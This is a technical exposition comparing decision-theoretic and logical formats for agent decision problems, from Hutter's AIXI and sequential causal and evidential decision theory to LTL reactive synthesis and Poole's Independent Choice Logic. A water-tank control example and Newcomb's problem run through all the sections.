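The agent and environment interact in cycles. In cycle k, the agent produces an output yₖ and then receives an input xₖ, which consists of an ordinary observation and a numerical reward rₖ, which may be zero. The interaction ends after m cycles, the agent's lifetime. The agent's utility is the sum of its rewards. The environment is a function μ that gives the probability of an input, given the history and the latest output. An input may depend on earlier outputs but not on later ones, a property that Hutter calls chronological. Under a strict rule such as "the sensor never errs",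 μ assigns probability zero to violations, whereas temporal logic would state the rule as a formula.

The agent's outputs appear in μ only as conditions, so μ contains no probabilities for what the agent will do. The format follows Savage in this respect, although it covers many steps.

### Computing the best policy

The value of a policy p is its expected sum of rewards:

V(p) = Σ (r₁ + … + rₘ) · μ(x₁…xₘ | y₁…yₘ),

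summed over all possible sequences of inputs, with the outputs that p produces in response to them. To find the best policy directly, one alternates between maximising over outputs and averaging over inputs. For two cycles the formula is

V\* = max over y₁ of Σ over x₁ of max over y₂ of Σ over x₂ of (r₁ + r₂) · μ(x₁x₂ | y₁y₂).

In TANK the agent reads the level before it sets the valve, whereas Hutter's agent always moves first. Each step of TANK therefore takes two cycles. The output in the first cycle has no effect, and the input is the sensor reading with a reward of 0. In the second cycle the output sets the valve, and the input is a reward equal to minus the cost. The calculation starts at the right-hand end of the formula:

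1. Given the level and the valve position, the reward is certain.
2. The best choice of y₂ is to open the valve after a high reading, for −10 instead of −100, and to shut it after a low reading, for 0 instead of −10.
3. Averaging over the two readings gives 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3.
4. Since y₁ has no effect, the maximum over y₁ is also −3.

Only four policies make the valve depend on the current reading alone or on nothing:

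| Policy | Average cost per step | Average cost over three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open only when the level is high | 3 | 9 |
| Always open | 10 | 30 |
| Always shut | 30 | 90 |
| Open only when the level is low | 37 | 111 |

The order of the operations represents what the agent knows when it acts. If the maximum over y₂ came before the average over x₁, the agent would have to set the valve without the reading. It could then achieve at most −10, so the sensor is worth 7 per step.

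The full problem has six cycles, but we can solve it one step at a time instead of working through six maxima. Hutter shows that if μ is a product of independent episodes, the best output in an episode depends only on what has happened in that episode. Each step of TANK is such an episode, so opening the valve only when the level is high is the best of all policies, and its value over three steps is −9. If the tank stayed full until someone drained it, the steps would not be independent, because opening the valve now would affect later costs.

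The lifetime m is part of the decision problem, and changing it can change which actions are best. In Hutter's chess example, the agent receives a reward only when it wins a game, so an agent that maximised only its next reward would play very badly.

Hutter assumes that rewards are never negative. TANK meets this condition if we add 100 to each valve-setting reward, which raises the value of every policy by 300 and leaves their order unchanged. The format also includes rewards in the agent's input, which can give the agent information it would otherwise lack. For example, if the sensor were faulty, an agent that shut the valve would learn the true level from the size of the bill.

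Many methods for planning over several steps summarise the past in a state, such as the current level of the tank, and assume that nothing else about the past matters. Hutter uses the complete history as the state. The format can then describe an environment with any kind of memory, but no state occurs twice, so an agent that doesn't know μ can't learn it by counting how often each outcome follows a given state.

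### AIXI and the unknown environment

Hutter's answer to this problem is an agent called AIXI, which replaces μ with a weighted mixture of all computable environments. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, defines the mixture as

ξ(x₁…xₖ | y₁…yₖ) = Σ 2^(−length of q),

where the sum covers every program q that produces the inputs x₁…xₖ when it is fed the outputs y₁…yₖ. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another has 1/1,024 of its weight. Programs that disagree with the history drop out of the sum. AIXI then chooses its outputs by the same alternation of maxima and averages, with ξ in place of μ.

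Whoever writes down such a problem specifies the possible outputs and inputs, the rewards and the lifetime, and picks a programming language for measuring program length. The only other background knowledge is the assumption that the environment's probabilities are computable.

Hutter shows that the expected sum of squared differences between ξ's predictions and the true probabilities is bounded, however long the interaction lasts. The bound is ln 2 times the length of the shortest program for μ, plus a constant. This result covers only the history that occurs. In TANK, an agent that always opened the valve could learn to predict every reading and every bill and still be wrong about the cost of shutting it. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee good choices, and Hutter presents AIXI's optimality as an expectation supported by analogy with pure prediction.

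### Functions that no program computes in time

No program can compute ξ exactly, so AIXI is an agent function without an agent program. Russell and Subramanian relate the two through an architecture, a machine that runs a program one time step at a time. At each step, the machine takes the program's internal state and the latest input and returns a new internal state and an output. An agent function is feasible on a machine if some program for that machine implements it. Feasibility is stricter than computability, as the chess program that loses on time shows.

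In TANK, suppose a controller needs a whole time step to process a reading, so that the valve position depends on the previous step's reading, which contains no information about the present level. A program that opens the valve after a high reading then opens it 30% of the time, whatever the level, and has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 100 = 24 per step. The best program for this machine keeps the valve open, at a cost of 10 per step. The function that costs 3 per step is still the best agent function, but it is not feasible on this machine.

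Russell and Subramanian call an agent perfectly rational if its function has the highest expected utility of all agent functions, and bounded-optimal if its program has the highest expected utility of all programs for its machine. A machine with finite memory always has a bounded-optimal program, because it can hold only finitely many different programs (2^(2^26) for eight megabytes), though finding that program may be infeasible.

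According to Hutter, his computable version of AIXI is superior to any agent whose program has at most l bits and uses at most time t per cycle, but it needs computing time of the order of t · 2^l per cycle. For programs of only 100 bits, this is about 10^30 times the time allowed to the agents it is compared with. It therefore cannot run on a machine that allows only time t per cycle, so it is not bounded-optimal for that machine.

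### NEWCOMB and the hidden state

NEWCOMB takes one cycle, and its input is the money received. The description must include the probability of receiving $1,000,000 given ONE, but the format doesn't determine whether this should be 0.99 or the probability p that the million is already in the box.

This format has the same ambiguity as Savage's. Hutter proves that one can replace μ with a probability distribution over deterministic environments, each a function from outputs to inputs. For NEWCOMB, these environments could be "the box is full" and "the box is empty", which give Savage's first table, or "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", which give his second.

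In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) trace the difficulty to the assumption, which they call dualism, that the environment has no information about the agent except its outputs. This is true for a program that plays chess but false in NEWCOMB, because the predictor knows something about the agent before the agent acts.

They therefore add a hidden state s, which the agent can't observe directly and which may influence both its outputs and its inputs. The model now gives a joint probability for the hidden state and the whole history:

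μ(s, history) = μ(s) · Π μ(yᵢ | s, earlier history) · μ(xᵢ | s, earlier history, yᵢ).

The new factor μ(yᵢ | s, earlier history) is the agent's estimate of its own behaviour. As with acts in Jeffrey's format, it must be above zero for every output. In their version of Newcomb's problem, s is the content of the opaque box. The box is full with probability 0.5, and the model gives ONE a probability of 0.99 if the box is full and 0.01 if it is empty. By Bayes' rule, the box is then full with probability 0.99 given ONE and 0.01 given BOTH.

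### One causal and two evidential extensions

For problems with many steps, Everitt and colleagues define three decision theories by the same recursion. Let h be the history so far, y the output that the policy π produces after h, and u(x) the utility of an input x. The value of the policy after h is

V(h) = Σ P(x) · (u(x) + V(hyx)), summed over all inputs x,

where hyx is the history extended by y and x, and V is zero at the end of the agent's lifetime. The theories differ only in P(x), the probability of the next input:

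- Sequential causal decision theory: P(x) = μ(x | h, do(y)) = Σ μ(s | h) · μ(x | s, h, y)
- Sequential action-evidential decision theory: P(x) = μ(x | h, y) = Σ μ(s | h, y) · μ(x | s, h, y)
- Sequential policy-evidential decision theory: P(x) = μ(x | h, π) = Σ μ(s | h, π) · μ(x | s, h, π)

The sums run over hidden states. The notation do(y) means the agent sets its output without treating it as evidence about s, and conditioning on π means conditioning on the agent following π until the end of its lifetime. With a single step, the two evidential theories agree, and both use probabilities conditional on the act, as in Jeffrey's formula.

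All three theories treat past outputs as evidence about the hidden state s, because h includes them. The action-evidential agent also treats the output it is considering as evidence, and the policy-evidential agent adds everything it would do later, including its responses to inputs that never arrive. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal theory for whole policies gives the same probabilities as the causal theory above. The two agree because interventions provide no evidence about s.

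Each theory recommends a time-consistent policy, which means that after every history the policy's next output is the best one by that theory's valuation. The agent therefore never plans to do something it will later refuse to do.

#### Looking into the box

In one of their examples, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The predictor's accuracy is 99%, and looking is free.

| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value | Causal value |
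|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |

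For the policy-evidential agent, looking and then taking one box is as good as not looking, but this plan isn't time-consistent. Once the agent has seen the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. Both evidential agents therefore take one box without looking. The action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking. The causal agent takes both boxes and doesn't care whether it looks.

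#### Signing a contract

In another example, before the prediction is made, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. If the agent signs, the predictor expects it to take one box. All three theories value signing and taking one box at $700,000. The evidential agents decline the contract because they would take one box anyway, which they value at $990,000 without the contract. The causal agent values declining at only $501,000, so it signs, and the fine then makes taking one box the better choice.

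#### The kitten and the doctor

The third sequential example builds on a one-step problem in which a parasite makes people fond of cats. The agent has the parasite with probability 0.5. Infected people pet a kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2. Illness lowers utility by 10, and petting raises it by 1. The evidential values are −7 for petting and −2 for not petting, while the causal values are −4 and −5. The causal agent pets the kitten because petting doesn't cause the infection.

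In the sequential version, the agent can first visit a doctor, who removes the parasite for a fee of 4. A healthy agent that skips the doctor always meets a kitten. An infected agent that skips the doctor meets one with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill immediately. Neither evidential agent would pet the kitten. The action-evidential agent gives immediate illness a probability of 0.4 if it skips the doctor, which makes skipping worth about −4.3, so it pays the fee. The policy-evidential agent also takes into account that it would not pet a kitten, which lowers the probability of immediate illness to 10/31, or about 0.32. Skipping the doctor is then worth about −3.5, so it does not go. The causal agent would pet the kitten, values skipping the doctor at −4.4, and goes to the doctor.

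#### Which agent wins

Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by which agent ends up with the most utility. They count one-boxing and petting the kitten as the winning moves, and conclude that neither causal nor evidential decision theory is the final answer. This standard is less neutral than it looks, because the two moves win under different comparisons. On average, people who take one box do better than people who take both, and people who leave the kitten alone do better than people who pet it. With the hidden state held fixed, taking both boxes gains $1,000 and petting gains 1. In both problems, the first comparison favours evidential decision theory and the second favours causal decision theory.

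The model can't express one possible defense of the difference, which is that the predictor, unlike the parasite, responds to how the agent decides. In both problems the hidden state influences the output and the input, and the description doesn't include how the agent decides.

The causal verdict also depends on what the modeller puts into the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that it is always possible to build a second model with a single hidden state and the same probabilities for all outputs and inputs. In the second model of NEWCOMB, chance determines the content of the box after the choice, with a 99% probability of matching it. Both evidential theories give the same answers as before, but the causal agent now takes one box, for an expected $990,000. Everitt and colleagues leave open which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

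### The agent outside its world

The general objection to Hutter's model is that it places the agent outside the world it acts on. Hutter pictures the agent and the environment as two computers that exchange symbols on shared tapes, each with a private tape that the other can't read. Real agents are physical systems inside their environments, which can inspect them, damage them or run copies of them. This matters for a machine that has to check, repair or upgrade itself, because μ cannot represent an input that is followed by a change in the policy. In addition, AIXI's hypotheses are all computable environments, but AIXI is not computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI.

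A hidden state only partly answers the objection. Everitt and colleagues concede that their agents don't model themselves as part of the environment. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that runs the agent's source code. The opponent defects if and only if the agent defects, but the connection is logical rather than causal, so their causal graph omits it.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, respond by changing what the agent predicts. A decoupled agent, their term for the older kind, has beliefs about environments, which may contain other agents but not the agent itself. An embedded agent has beliefs about universes, each of which combines an environment with a policy for the agent, so it predicts its own outputs as well as its inputs.

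The change affects how the agent weighs its hypotheses when it considers an output y after a history h. Let w be the agent's weight for a hypothesis. The probability of the next input x is

- for a decoupled agent: Σ w(ν | h) · ν(x | h, y), summed over environments ν
- for an embedded agent: Σ w(λ | h, y) · λ(x | h, y), summed over universes λ

By Bayes' rule, w(λ | h, y) is proportional to w(λ | h) · λ(y | h), so an output shifts weight toward the universes in which the agent was more likely to produce it. The universes λ play the same role as the hidden states in action-evidential decision theory.

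A decoupled agent chooses the policy with the highest value in its mixture of environments. An embedded best response is a policy that is best given the agent's beliefs about the universe, including beliefs about itself and about how its behaviour correlates with that of others. Meulemans and colleagues note that choosing policies this way leads agents to reason as evidential decision theory recommends.

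Suppose an embedded agent in NEWCOMB considers two universes equally likely. In one, the box is full and the agent takes one box with probability 0.99. In the other, the box is empty and the agent takes both with probability 0.99. Conditioning on ONE raises the weight of the first universe from 0.5 to 0.99. This gives the evidential values again, so the agent takes one box. A decoupled agent takes both boxes if it considers a full and an empty box equally likely.

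This calculation uses the agent's probabilities for its own acts, which Levi and Spohn would prohibit. Spohn's argument that such probabilities play no role in decisions fails here, because the agent needs λ(y | h) to calculate how likely each input is given an output.

#### Where the correlation comes from

In this example the correlation was simply part of the agent's beliefs. To explain why an agent would have such beliefs, Meulemans and colleagues again weight hypotheses by program length. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, since the program can use the shared part twice. They prove that such a prior always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical copies, the agent can then treat its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate, whereas a decoupled agent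 in classical game theory defects.

Learning in such a world requires what game theorists call a grain of truth: the agent's hypotheses must include the true universe with a probability above zero. This is hard to arrange when several agents model each other. If one agent adds a second agent's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change. The second agent must then add this new policy, which may change the second agent's best policy in turn. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this regress by proving the existence of a prediction method, the Reflective Universal Inductor, that can reason consistently about universes whose agents use the same method.

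Under this condition, embedded agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is close to a best response given its own beliefs. Converging to an equilibrium based on the agents' true similarities requires additional conditions.

Self-prediction resolves the part of the objection about predictors and copies. The boundary between agent and environment remains, because a universe in this framework generates an alternating sequence of outputs and inputs. The gap in Hutter's convergence result also remains. An embedded agent that always takes one box can learn to predict its choice and its payment, but the true history never contains BOTH, so its estimate of what it would receive for taking both boxes still depends on its prior.

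## Inputs and outputs as true-or-false signals: temporal logic and synthesis

Reactive synthesis, a branch of computer science that constructs controllers and circuits from logical requirements, looks for a policy that succeeds whatever the inputs are, so it doesn't need the probabilities that Hutter's format requires for every input. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) describes the standard problem as a game. At each step, the environment sets some Boolean propositions to true or false, and the agent sets others. Their choices produce an infinite history, and the agent wins if that history satisfies a given formula.

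In TANK, the environment controls the proposition *high* and the agent controls *open*. The level is low when *high* is false, and the valve is shut when *open* is false. The tank now runs for ever, except in passages that mention three steps.

### The temporal operators

The formula usually belongs to linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. LTL adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". At a step t, they have these meanings:

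- *next* A: A is true at step t + 1.
- A *until* B: B is true at t or some later step, and A is true at every step from t up to that one.
- *eventually* A: A is true at t or some later step. This abbreviates "*true* until A".
- *always* A: A is true at t and every later step. This abbreviates "not eventually not A".

The @ notation from automated planning needs a separate axiom about the valve for every step, so an endless run would need infinitely many. In LTL one formula is enough:

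always ((high → open) ∧ (¬high → ¬open)).

This formula, MATCH for short, requires the valve to be open when the level is high and shut when it is low. Other formulas connect different steps. "Always (high → next open)" requires the valve to be open one step after each high reading, and "always (high → eventually open)" allows any finite delay.

The last formula is a liveness requirement, meaning that something good must eventually happen. MATCH is a safety requirement, meaning that something bad must never happen. A single wrong valve setting violates MATCH permanently, but no finite history can violate "always (high → eventually open)", because the valve might still open later.

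### Realizability and the order of moves

A formula is realizable if some policy satisfies it against every possible sequence of inputs. *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) gives the exact definition for an agent that reads each input before it responds. A policy σ assigns an output to every non-empty sequence of inputs. The formula is realizable if there is a σ such that, for every infinite sequence x₀x₁x₂…, the history

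(x₀, σ(x₀)), (x₁, σ(x₀x₁)), (x₂, σ(x₀x₁x₂)), …

satisfies it. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*, let the agent move first instead. The policy then also assigns an output to the empty sequence, and each output depends only on the inputs of earlier steps.

MATCH is realizable if the agent reads the level first, because the policy "open if and only if the current reading is high" satisfies it on every input sequence. If the agent must move first, MATCH is unrealizable. Opening the valve first fails on any sequence that starts with a low level, and shutting it first fails on any sequence that starts with a high one. Since the earlier inputs determine the policy's next output, the environment can make the policy wrong at every step by choosing the level that doesn't match.

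| Policy that moves first | Levels that make it wrong at every step |
|---|---|
| Always open | low, low, low, low, … |
| Always shut | high, high, high, high, … |
| Shut at first, then open exactly when the previous level was high | high, low, high, low, … |

For every sequence of levels, some sequence of valve settings satisfies the formula, but the agent moves first and would have to know the next level to find those settings. *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* (Pnueli, 2006) distinguishes specifications that fail because they are inconsistent, like "g and not g", from consistent ones that fail because they require "clairvoyance".

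A problem in this format therefore needs a stated order of moves as well as a formula. The synthesis tool described in *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) has a setting for this order, with the values "mealy" and "moore", named after two kinds of finite machine. A Mealy machine's output may depend on the current input, while a Moore machine's output depends only on its current state. The user can also list inputs that the agent never observes, as NEWCOMB would need for its forecast.

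### From Church's problem to current tools

The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957 at a summer institute at Cornell University. Given a requirement on a circuit, expressed in a suitable logical system, the task is to find a circuit that meets the requirement or determine that there is none. *Optimizing Winning Strategies in Regular Infinite Games* (Thomas, 2008) quotes Church's statement of the problem.

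According to Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, in 1969 Büchi and Landweber solved the problem by treating it as an infinite game between the system and its environment, and Michael Rabin solved it with automata that read infinite trees. The winner of such a game always has a strategy that needs only finite memory, so the solution is a finite machine even though the formula is about infinite histories.

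These early methods used a more expressive logic than LTL, and no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time they need. LTL reduced that time, but the first attempts to use it did not distinguish consistent formulas from realizable ones. According to Pnueli, Pierre Wolper and Allen Emerson both concluded around 1981 that a specification is realizable if and only if some history satisfies it, which is true only if the environment cooperates fully. In the late 1980s, Pnueli and Roni Rosner required the system to succeed in every environment, including hostile ones.

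They also showed that the problem is then 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that the time needed in the worst case is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A quantity such as 2^(2^n) is about four billion for n = 5 and about 1.8 × 10^19 for n = 6. The two exponentials come from the first steps of the standard method:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that reads a history and accepts it if it satisfies the formula. This automaton may have several possible next states, and it can be exponentially larger than the formula.
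2. Convert it into a deterministic automaton, with exactly one next state for each combination of input and output. This can add a second exponential.
3. Treat the deterministic automaton as a game board and look for a strategy that keeps the agent winning.

For MATCH the board has only two states, "no mismatch so far" and "mismatch". An agent that reads first can avoid a mismatch forever, but the environment can immediately force one on an agent that moves first.

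Many formulas are much easier than the worst case. Křetínský and colleagues tested their tool, SemML 2.0, on the 1,585 benchmark problems of the 2025 synthesis competition. Given 30 minutes per problem, it determined whether the formula was realizable in 1,412 cases. All four tools they compared solved 924 of the problems in under ten seconds, and 128 problems were not solved by any of them.

Language models now do better than the competition's winner, ltlsynt. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote a hardware design for each specification, or an environment strategy to prove that no design exists. A model checker, a program that exhaustively tests a design against a formula, then confirmed the answer or returned a history on which it failed. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of 1,586 problems at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of this feedback, while ltlsynt solved 1,297. With its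 reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved only 123. The model checker guarantees that a confirmed answer is correct, however GPT-5.5 found it.

The same system can start from an ordinary English description and produce the formula first, so that a designer can inspect it. This matters because a tool may satisfy a formula in ways the designer didn't intend. Finkbeiner specifies an arbiter, a circuit that shares a resource between two clients. It must answer every request with a grant, at once or later, and never give both clients a grant at the same time. A circuit that ignores all requests and alternates between the two grants meets this specification.

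Some tools also handle more than Boolean signals. *sweap* (Azzopardi, Di Stefano and Piterman, 2026) presents a tool for systems with integer variables, which could represent the tank's level in litres. The tool relies on finite-state synthesis tools for part of the work.

### Background knowledge as an assumption

Many reasonable goals are unrealizable without background knowledge. In Pnueli's arbiter example, a client that has received the resource might never release it, and the arbiter could then never serve anyone else. The specification needs an assumption that clients release the resource after receiving it. In general, the background knowledge K becomes an assumption A about the environment, and the agent must satisfy the implication A → G, where G is the goal.

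A stronger assumption makes the problem easier but can make the solution useless. If K contains "the level is always low", MATCH becomes realizable for an agent that moves first, and the agent then keeps the valve shut. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives a similar example, with a system that receives requests and cancellations. Assuming that nobody ever cancels makes the specification realizable, but the resulting system would ignore the cancel signal.

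A different problem arises if the agent can influence whether A is true, because it can then satisfy A → G vacuously, by making A false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a football coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured, and who then injures one of the players. Their formal example has two assumptions and a goal:

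- Requests keep coming, without end.
- After a request, there is no further request until there has been a grant.
- Goal: a grant follows each request at the next step.

A system that never gives a grant satisfies the implication. After the first request, the second assumption forbids any more requests, but the first assumption requires them. At least one assumption must fail, so the implication holds whether or not the system meets the goal. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) notes that synthesis tools regularly produce such systems.

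NEWCOMB with a perfect predictor can produce an extreme case. Let the environment control *saw-one* and the agent control *one*. The assumption is that *saw-one* is true if and only if *one* is, and the goal is to receive $1,001,000. Suppose that the agent can read the forecast, unlike in the original problem. It can then always do the opposite, which makes the assumption false on every history and so satisfies the implication from assumption to goal. When the forecast is "both boxes", the agent takes one box and receives nothing, yet this counts as a success under the specification.

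#### Repairs

One repair, used by De Giacomo and colleagues, is to allow an assumption only if the environment has a strategy that keeps it true whatever the agent does. Similarly, *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) studies "ensurable" assumptions, which no strategy of the agent can make false. This excludes the example with requests and grants. Bloem and colleagues consider a condition of this kind rather strong because many useful descriptions of an environment fail it.

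In NEWCOMB, the condition makes the result depend on the order of moves. If the forecast comes first, the environment can't guarantee that the forecast will match the agent's choice, so the sentence about the perfect predictor is not a permissible assumption. If the agent moves first, the environment can copy its choice, so the sentence is permissible. Taking one box then guarantees $1,000,000, while taking both guarantees only $1,000. The order of moves therefore settles in advance what depended on the choice of states in Savage's format.

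Another repair changes the meaning of the implication so that the agent must satisfy its safety goals at least for as long as the environment satisfies its safety assumptions. A system that withholds the first grant then loses at once, because it violates its goal before the environment has violated any assumption. The repair fails if the goal is only that each request eventually receives a grant, since no finite history violates that goal. This reading of the implication comes from GR(1), a restricted class of specifications in which the implication has the form "if each of these conditions is true infinitely often, then so is each of those". In *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues solve such problems with effort quadratic in the number of states.

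*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* also covers this case. The environment satisfies its assumptions as long as the agent doesn't prevent it, and the policy has to ensure both the assumptions and the goal. The system that never gives grants fails because it prevents further requests.

It is also possible to rank the four combinations of A and G instead of treating three of them as equally good. Bloem and colleagues give the following numbers, in which only the order within each column matters:

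| | Plain implication | Error-resilient synthesis | Cooperative synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true, G true | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A false, G true | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| A true, G false | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A false, G false | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The middle column addresses laziness. In one example, a flight control system assumes that fewer than 100 planes arrive simultaneously. When too many arrive, the plain implication lets it serve none of them, even though it could still handle most. The last column suits an environment made up of other components of the same system, where forcing an assumption to fail damages the whole system. These rankings are simple utility functions, which the plain format was meant to avoid.

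### Finite histories

TANK originally had three steps, and a version of the logic called LTLf handles such finite histories. It has the same operators, but it must define what "next" means at the last step. De Giacomo and colleagues define "next A" as false there because no next step exists. They therefore add "weak next A", which is true if there is no next step or if A is true at the next step. "Always (high → next open)" is false on every history that ends with a high level. If "weak next" replaces "next", a high level at the last step no longer makes the formula false.

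"Weak next *false*" is true only at the last step, so "next next weak next *false*" describes exactly the histories with three steps. The problem statement may need this addition because, in De Giacomo and colleagues' definition, the agent succeeds as soon as some finite initial part of the history satisfies the formula. Without it, an agent that reads first could satisfy MATCH by setting the valve correctly once.

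Synthesis for LTLf is also 2EXPTIME-complete, as *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) notes, but it is easier in practice because it uses ordinary automata on finite words, for which good algorithms exist. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) extends this advantage to infinite histories. LTL formulas in a certain normal form can be translated in linear time into LTLf+, a logic for describing infinite histories with LTLf formulas about their finite parts. Most of the reasoning then uses the simpler finite-word automata.

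### Policies that do their best

If a goal is unrealizable, the standard problem has no solution, and its statement gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. Best-effort synthesis uses a weaker criterion. One policy strictly dominates another if it reaches the goal against every environment strategy against which the other does, and against at least one more. A policy is best-effort if no policy strictly dominates it. De Giacomo and colleagues list three properties of this criterion:

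- A best-effort policy always exists.
- If some policy guarantees the goal, the best-effort policies are exactly those that guarantee it.
- Finding one is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in this respect it is no harder than ordinary synthesis.

The algorithm combines two strategies on the same game board. The agent plays a winning strategy in states from which it can force a win, and in other states it plays one that would win if the environment cooperated. As *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) explains, if the environment's behaviour makes the goal enforceable partway through, a best-effort policy enforces it from then on.

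Bloem and colleagues give an example where the criterion is useful. The agent's goal is that, infinitely often, it sets its output to true and the environment sets the input to true one step later. No policy can guarantee this, but a policy that never sets the output to true fails against every environment, so any policy with some chance of success strictly dominates it.

When the agent moves first in the three-step TANK, the criterion doesn't help it choose a policy. Each of its 128 policies satisfies MATCH on exactly one of the eight possible sequences of levels, the one that agrees with the policy's settings at every step. No policy succeeds on every sequence where another does and also on one where the other fails, so all 128 are best-effort.

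In NEWCOMB, if the forecast comes first and the specification assumes nothing about its accuracy, the result depends on the goal. If the goal is to receive at least $1,000, taking both boxes always succeeds, while taking one succeeds only if the predictor forecast one box. If the goal is at least $1,001,000, only taking both boxes can succeed. If it is at least $1,000,000, either choice succeeds exactly when the predictor forecast one box. Best-effort synthesis therefore ranks taking both boxes higher or ranks the two choices equally, which is the dominance argument from Savage's first table.

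### Restoring probabilities and utilities

Some of the 128 policies in TANK are much better than others. High levels are less common than low ones, and failing to open the valve is ten times as bad as opening it unnecessarily. An LTL formula can't express either fact, since it only divides histories into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

A labelled Markov decision process can express both. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a labelling function L, which assigns to each state the set of propositions true in it. A run through the states therefore produces a history on which we can evaluate a formula. Costs or utilities are assigned directly to the states and actions. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) places Markov decision processes in a sequence of increasingly expressive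 models that starts with transition systems, which have no probabilities, and continues to models in which the agent can't observe the state.

If the agent moves first in TANK, a state can record the valve position and the level that follows. The actions "open" and "shut" each lead to a high level with probability 0.3 and a low level with probability 0.7.

| State | Label | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Valve open, level high | {high, open} | 10 |
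| Valve open, level low | {open} | 10 |
| Valve shut, level high | {high} | 100 |
| Valve shut, level low | { } | 0 |

MATCH is true of a run if it visits only states in the first and last rows. Over three steps, always shutting the valve satisfies MATCH with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, the highest any policy can reach, and always opening it does so with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. But always shutting the valve has an expected cost of 90, while always opening it has an expected cost of 30, the lowest possible. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula would choose a policy with three times the minimum expected cost. Over an endless run, every policy satisfies MATCH with probability zero, so only the costs can distinguish them.

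The labelling function also determines how much detail the formula can use. If the states recorded the level in litres, L might assign *high* to every level above 400. The formula could then not distinguish 401 litres from 499, although 499 may be far more dangerous. A cost function on the states could still assign them different values.

Bloem and colleagues point out that a policy that is optimal against a random environment may lose against a hostile one, so probabilities don't replace guarantees. They suggest using probabilities to choose among policies that all guarantee the goal, or to guide the agent in states where it can guarantee nothing. They also mention methods that combine worst-case and probabilistic requirements. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes reactive decision-making as a common framework for two-player games and Markov decision processes.

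NEWCOMB, however, is as ambiguous in a labelled Markov decision process as in Hutter's format. Both formats require a single probability of receiving $1,000,000 after the action *one*.

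## Choices plus rules: decision problems as logical theories

In reactive synthesis, an agent can satisfy a specification by making one of its assumptions false. Poole (1997), in *The Independent Choice Logic for modelling multiple agents under uncertainty*, describes a logic that rules this out, because its background knowledge never restricts what anyone may choose. It has three components:

- An alternative is a set of mutually exclusive propositions, such as {high, low}. Poole calls its members atomic choices.
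- Each alternative belongs to one agent, which picks exactly one member. Nature counts as an agent, and its picks have probabilities.
- Rules derive every other proposition, including the utilities, from the atomic choices.

A world consists of one pick from every alternative and everything the rules derive from those picks. Picks from different alternatives are independent, so the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its picks. These probabilities are the weights in a strategy's expected utility.

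Whoever writes down a problem must decide who resolves each uncertainty. In Poole's example of a penalty kick, the kicker and the goalie each pick left or right, and nature determines whether the ball goes in. The probability of a goal is 0.9 if both pick left or both pick right, 0.1 if the kicker picks left and the goalie right, and 0.2 if the kicker picks right and the goalie left. The kicker could calculate the better side if nature chose the goalie's direction, but because another agent chooses it, the kicker's strategies have no expected utility until the goalie's strategy is fixed. Poole uses the game-theoretic equilibrium, in which the kicker picks right with probability 8/15, the goalie picks right with probability 7/15, and a goal has probability 79/150, or about 0.53.

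### Restrictions on the rules

A rule has the form "head ← body". A proposition is true in a world if and only if it is one of the picks or the head of a rule whose body is true there. If nothing makes a proposition true, its negation is true, a convention called negation as failure. Poole restricts the rules so that each combination of picks produces exactly one world.

No atomic choice may be the head of a rule. Suppose *open* and *shut* form one of the agent's alternatives, and someone adds the rule "shut ← low". If nature picks *low* and the agent picks *open*, the valve is both open and shut. A constraint such as "never low and open" is also a problem, because it removes a combination that has positive probability whenever the agent might open the valve, so the probabilities of the remaining worlds no longer add up to 1.

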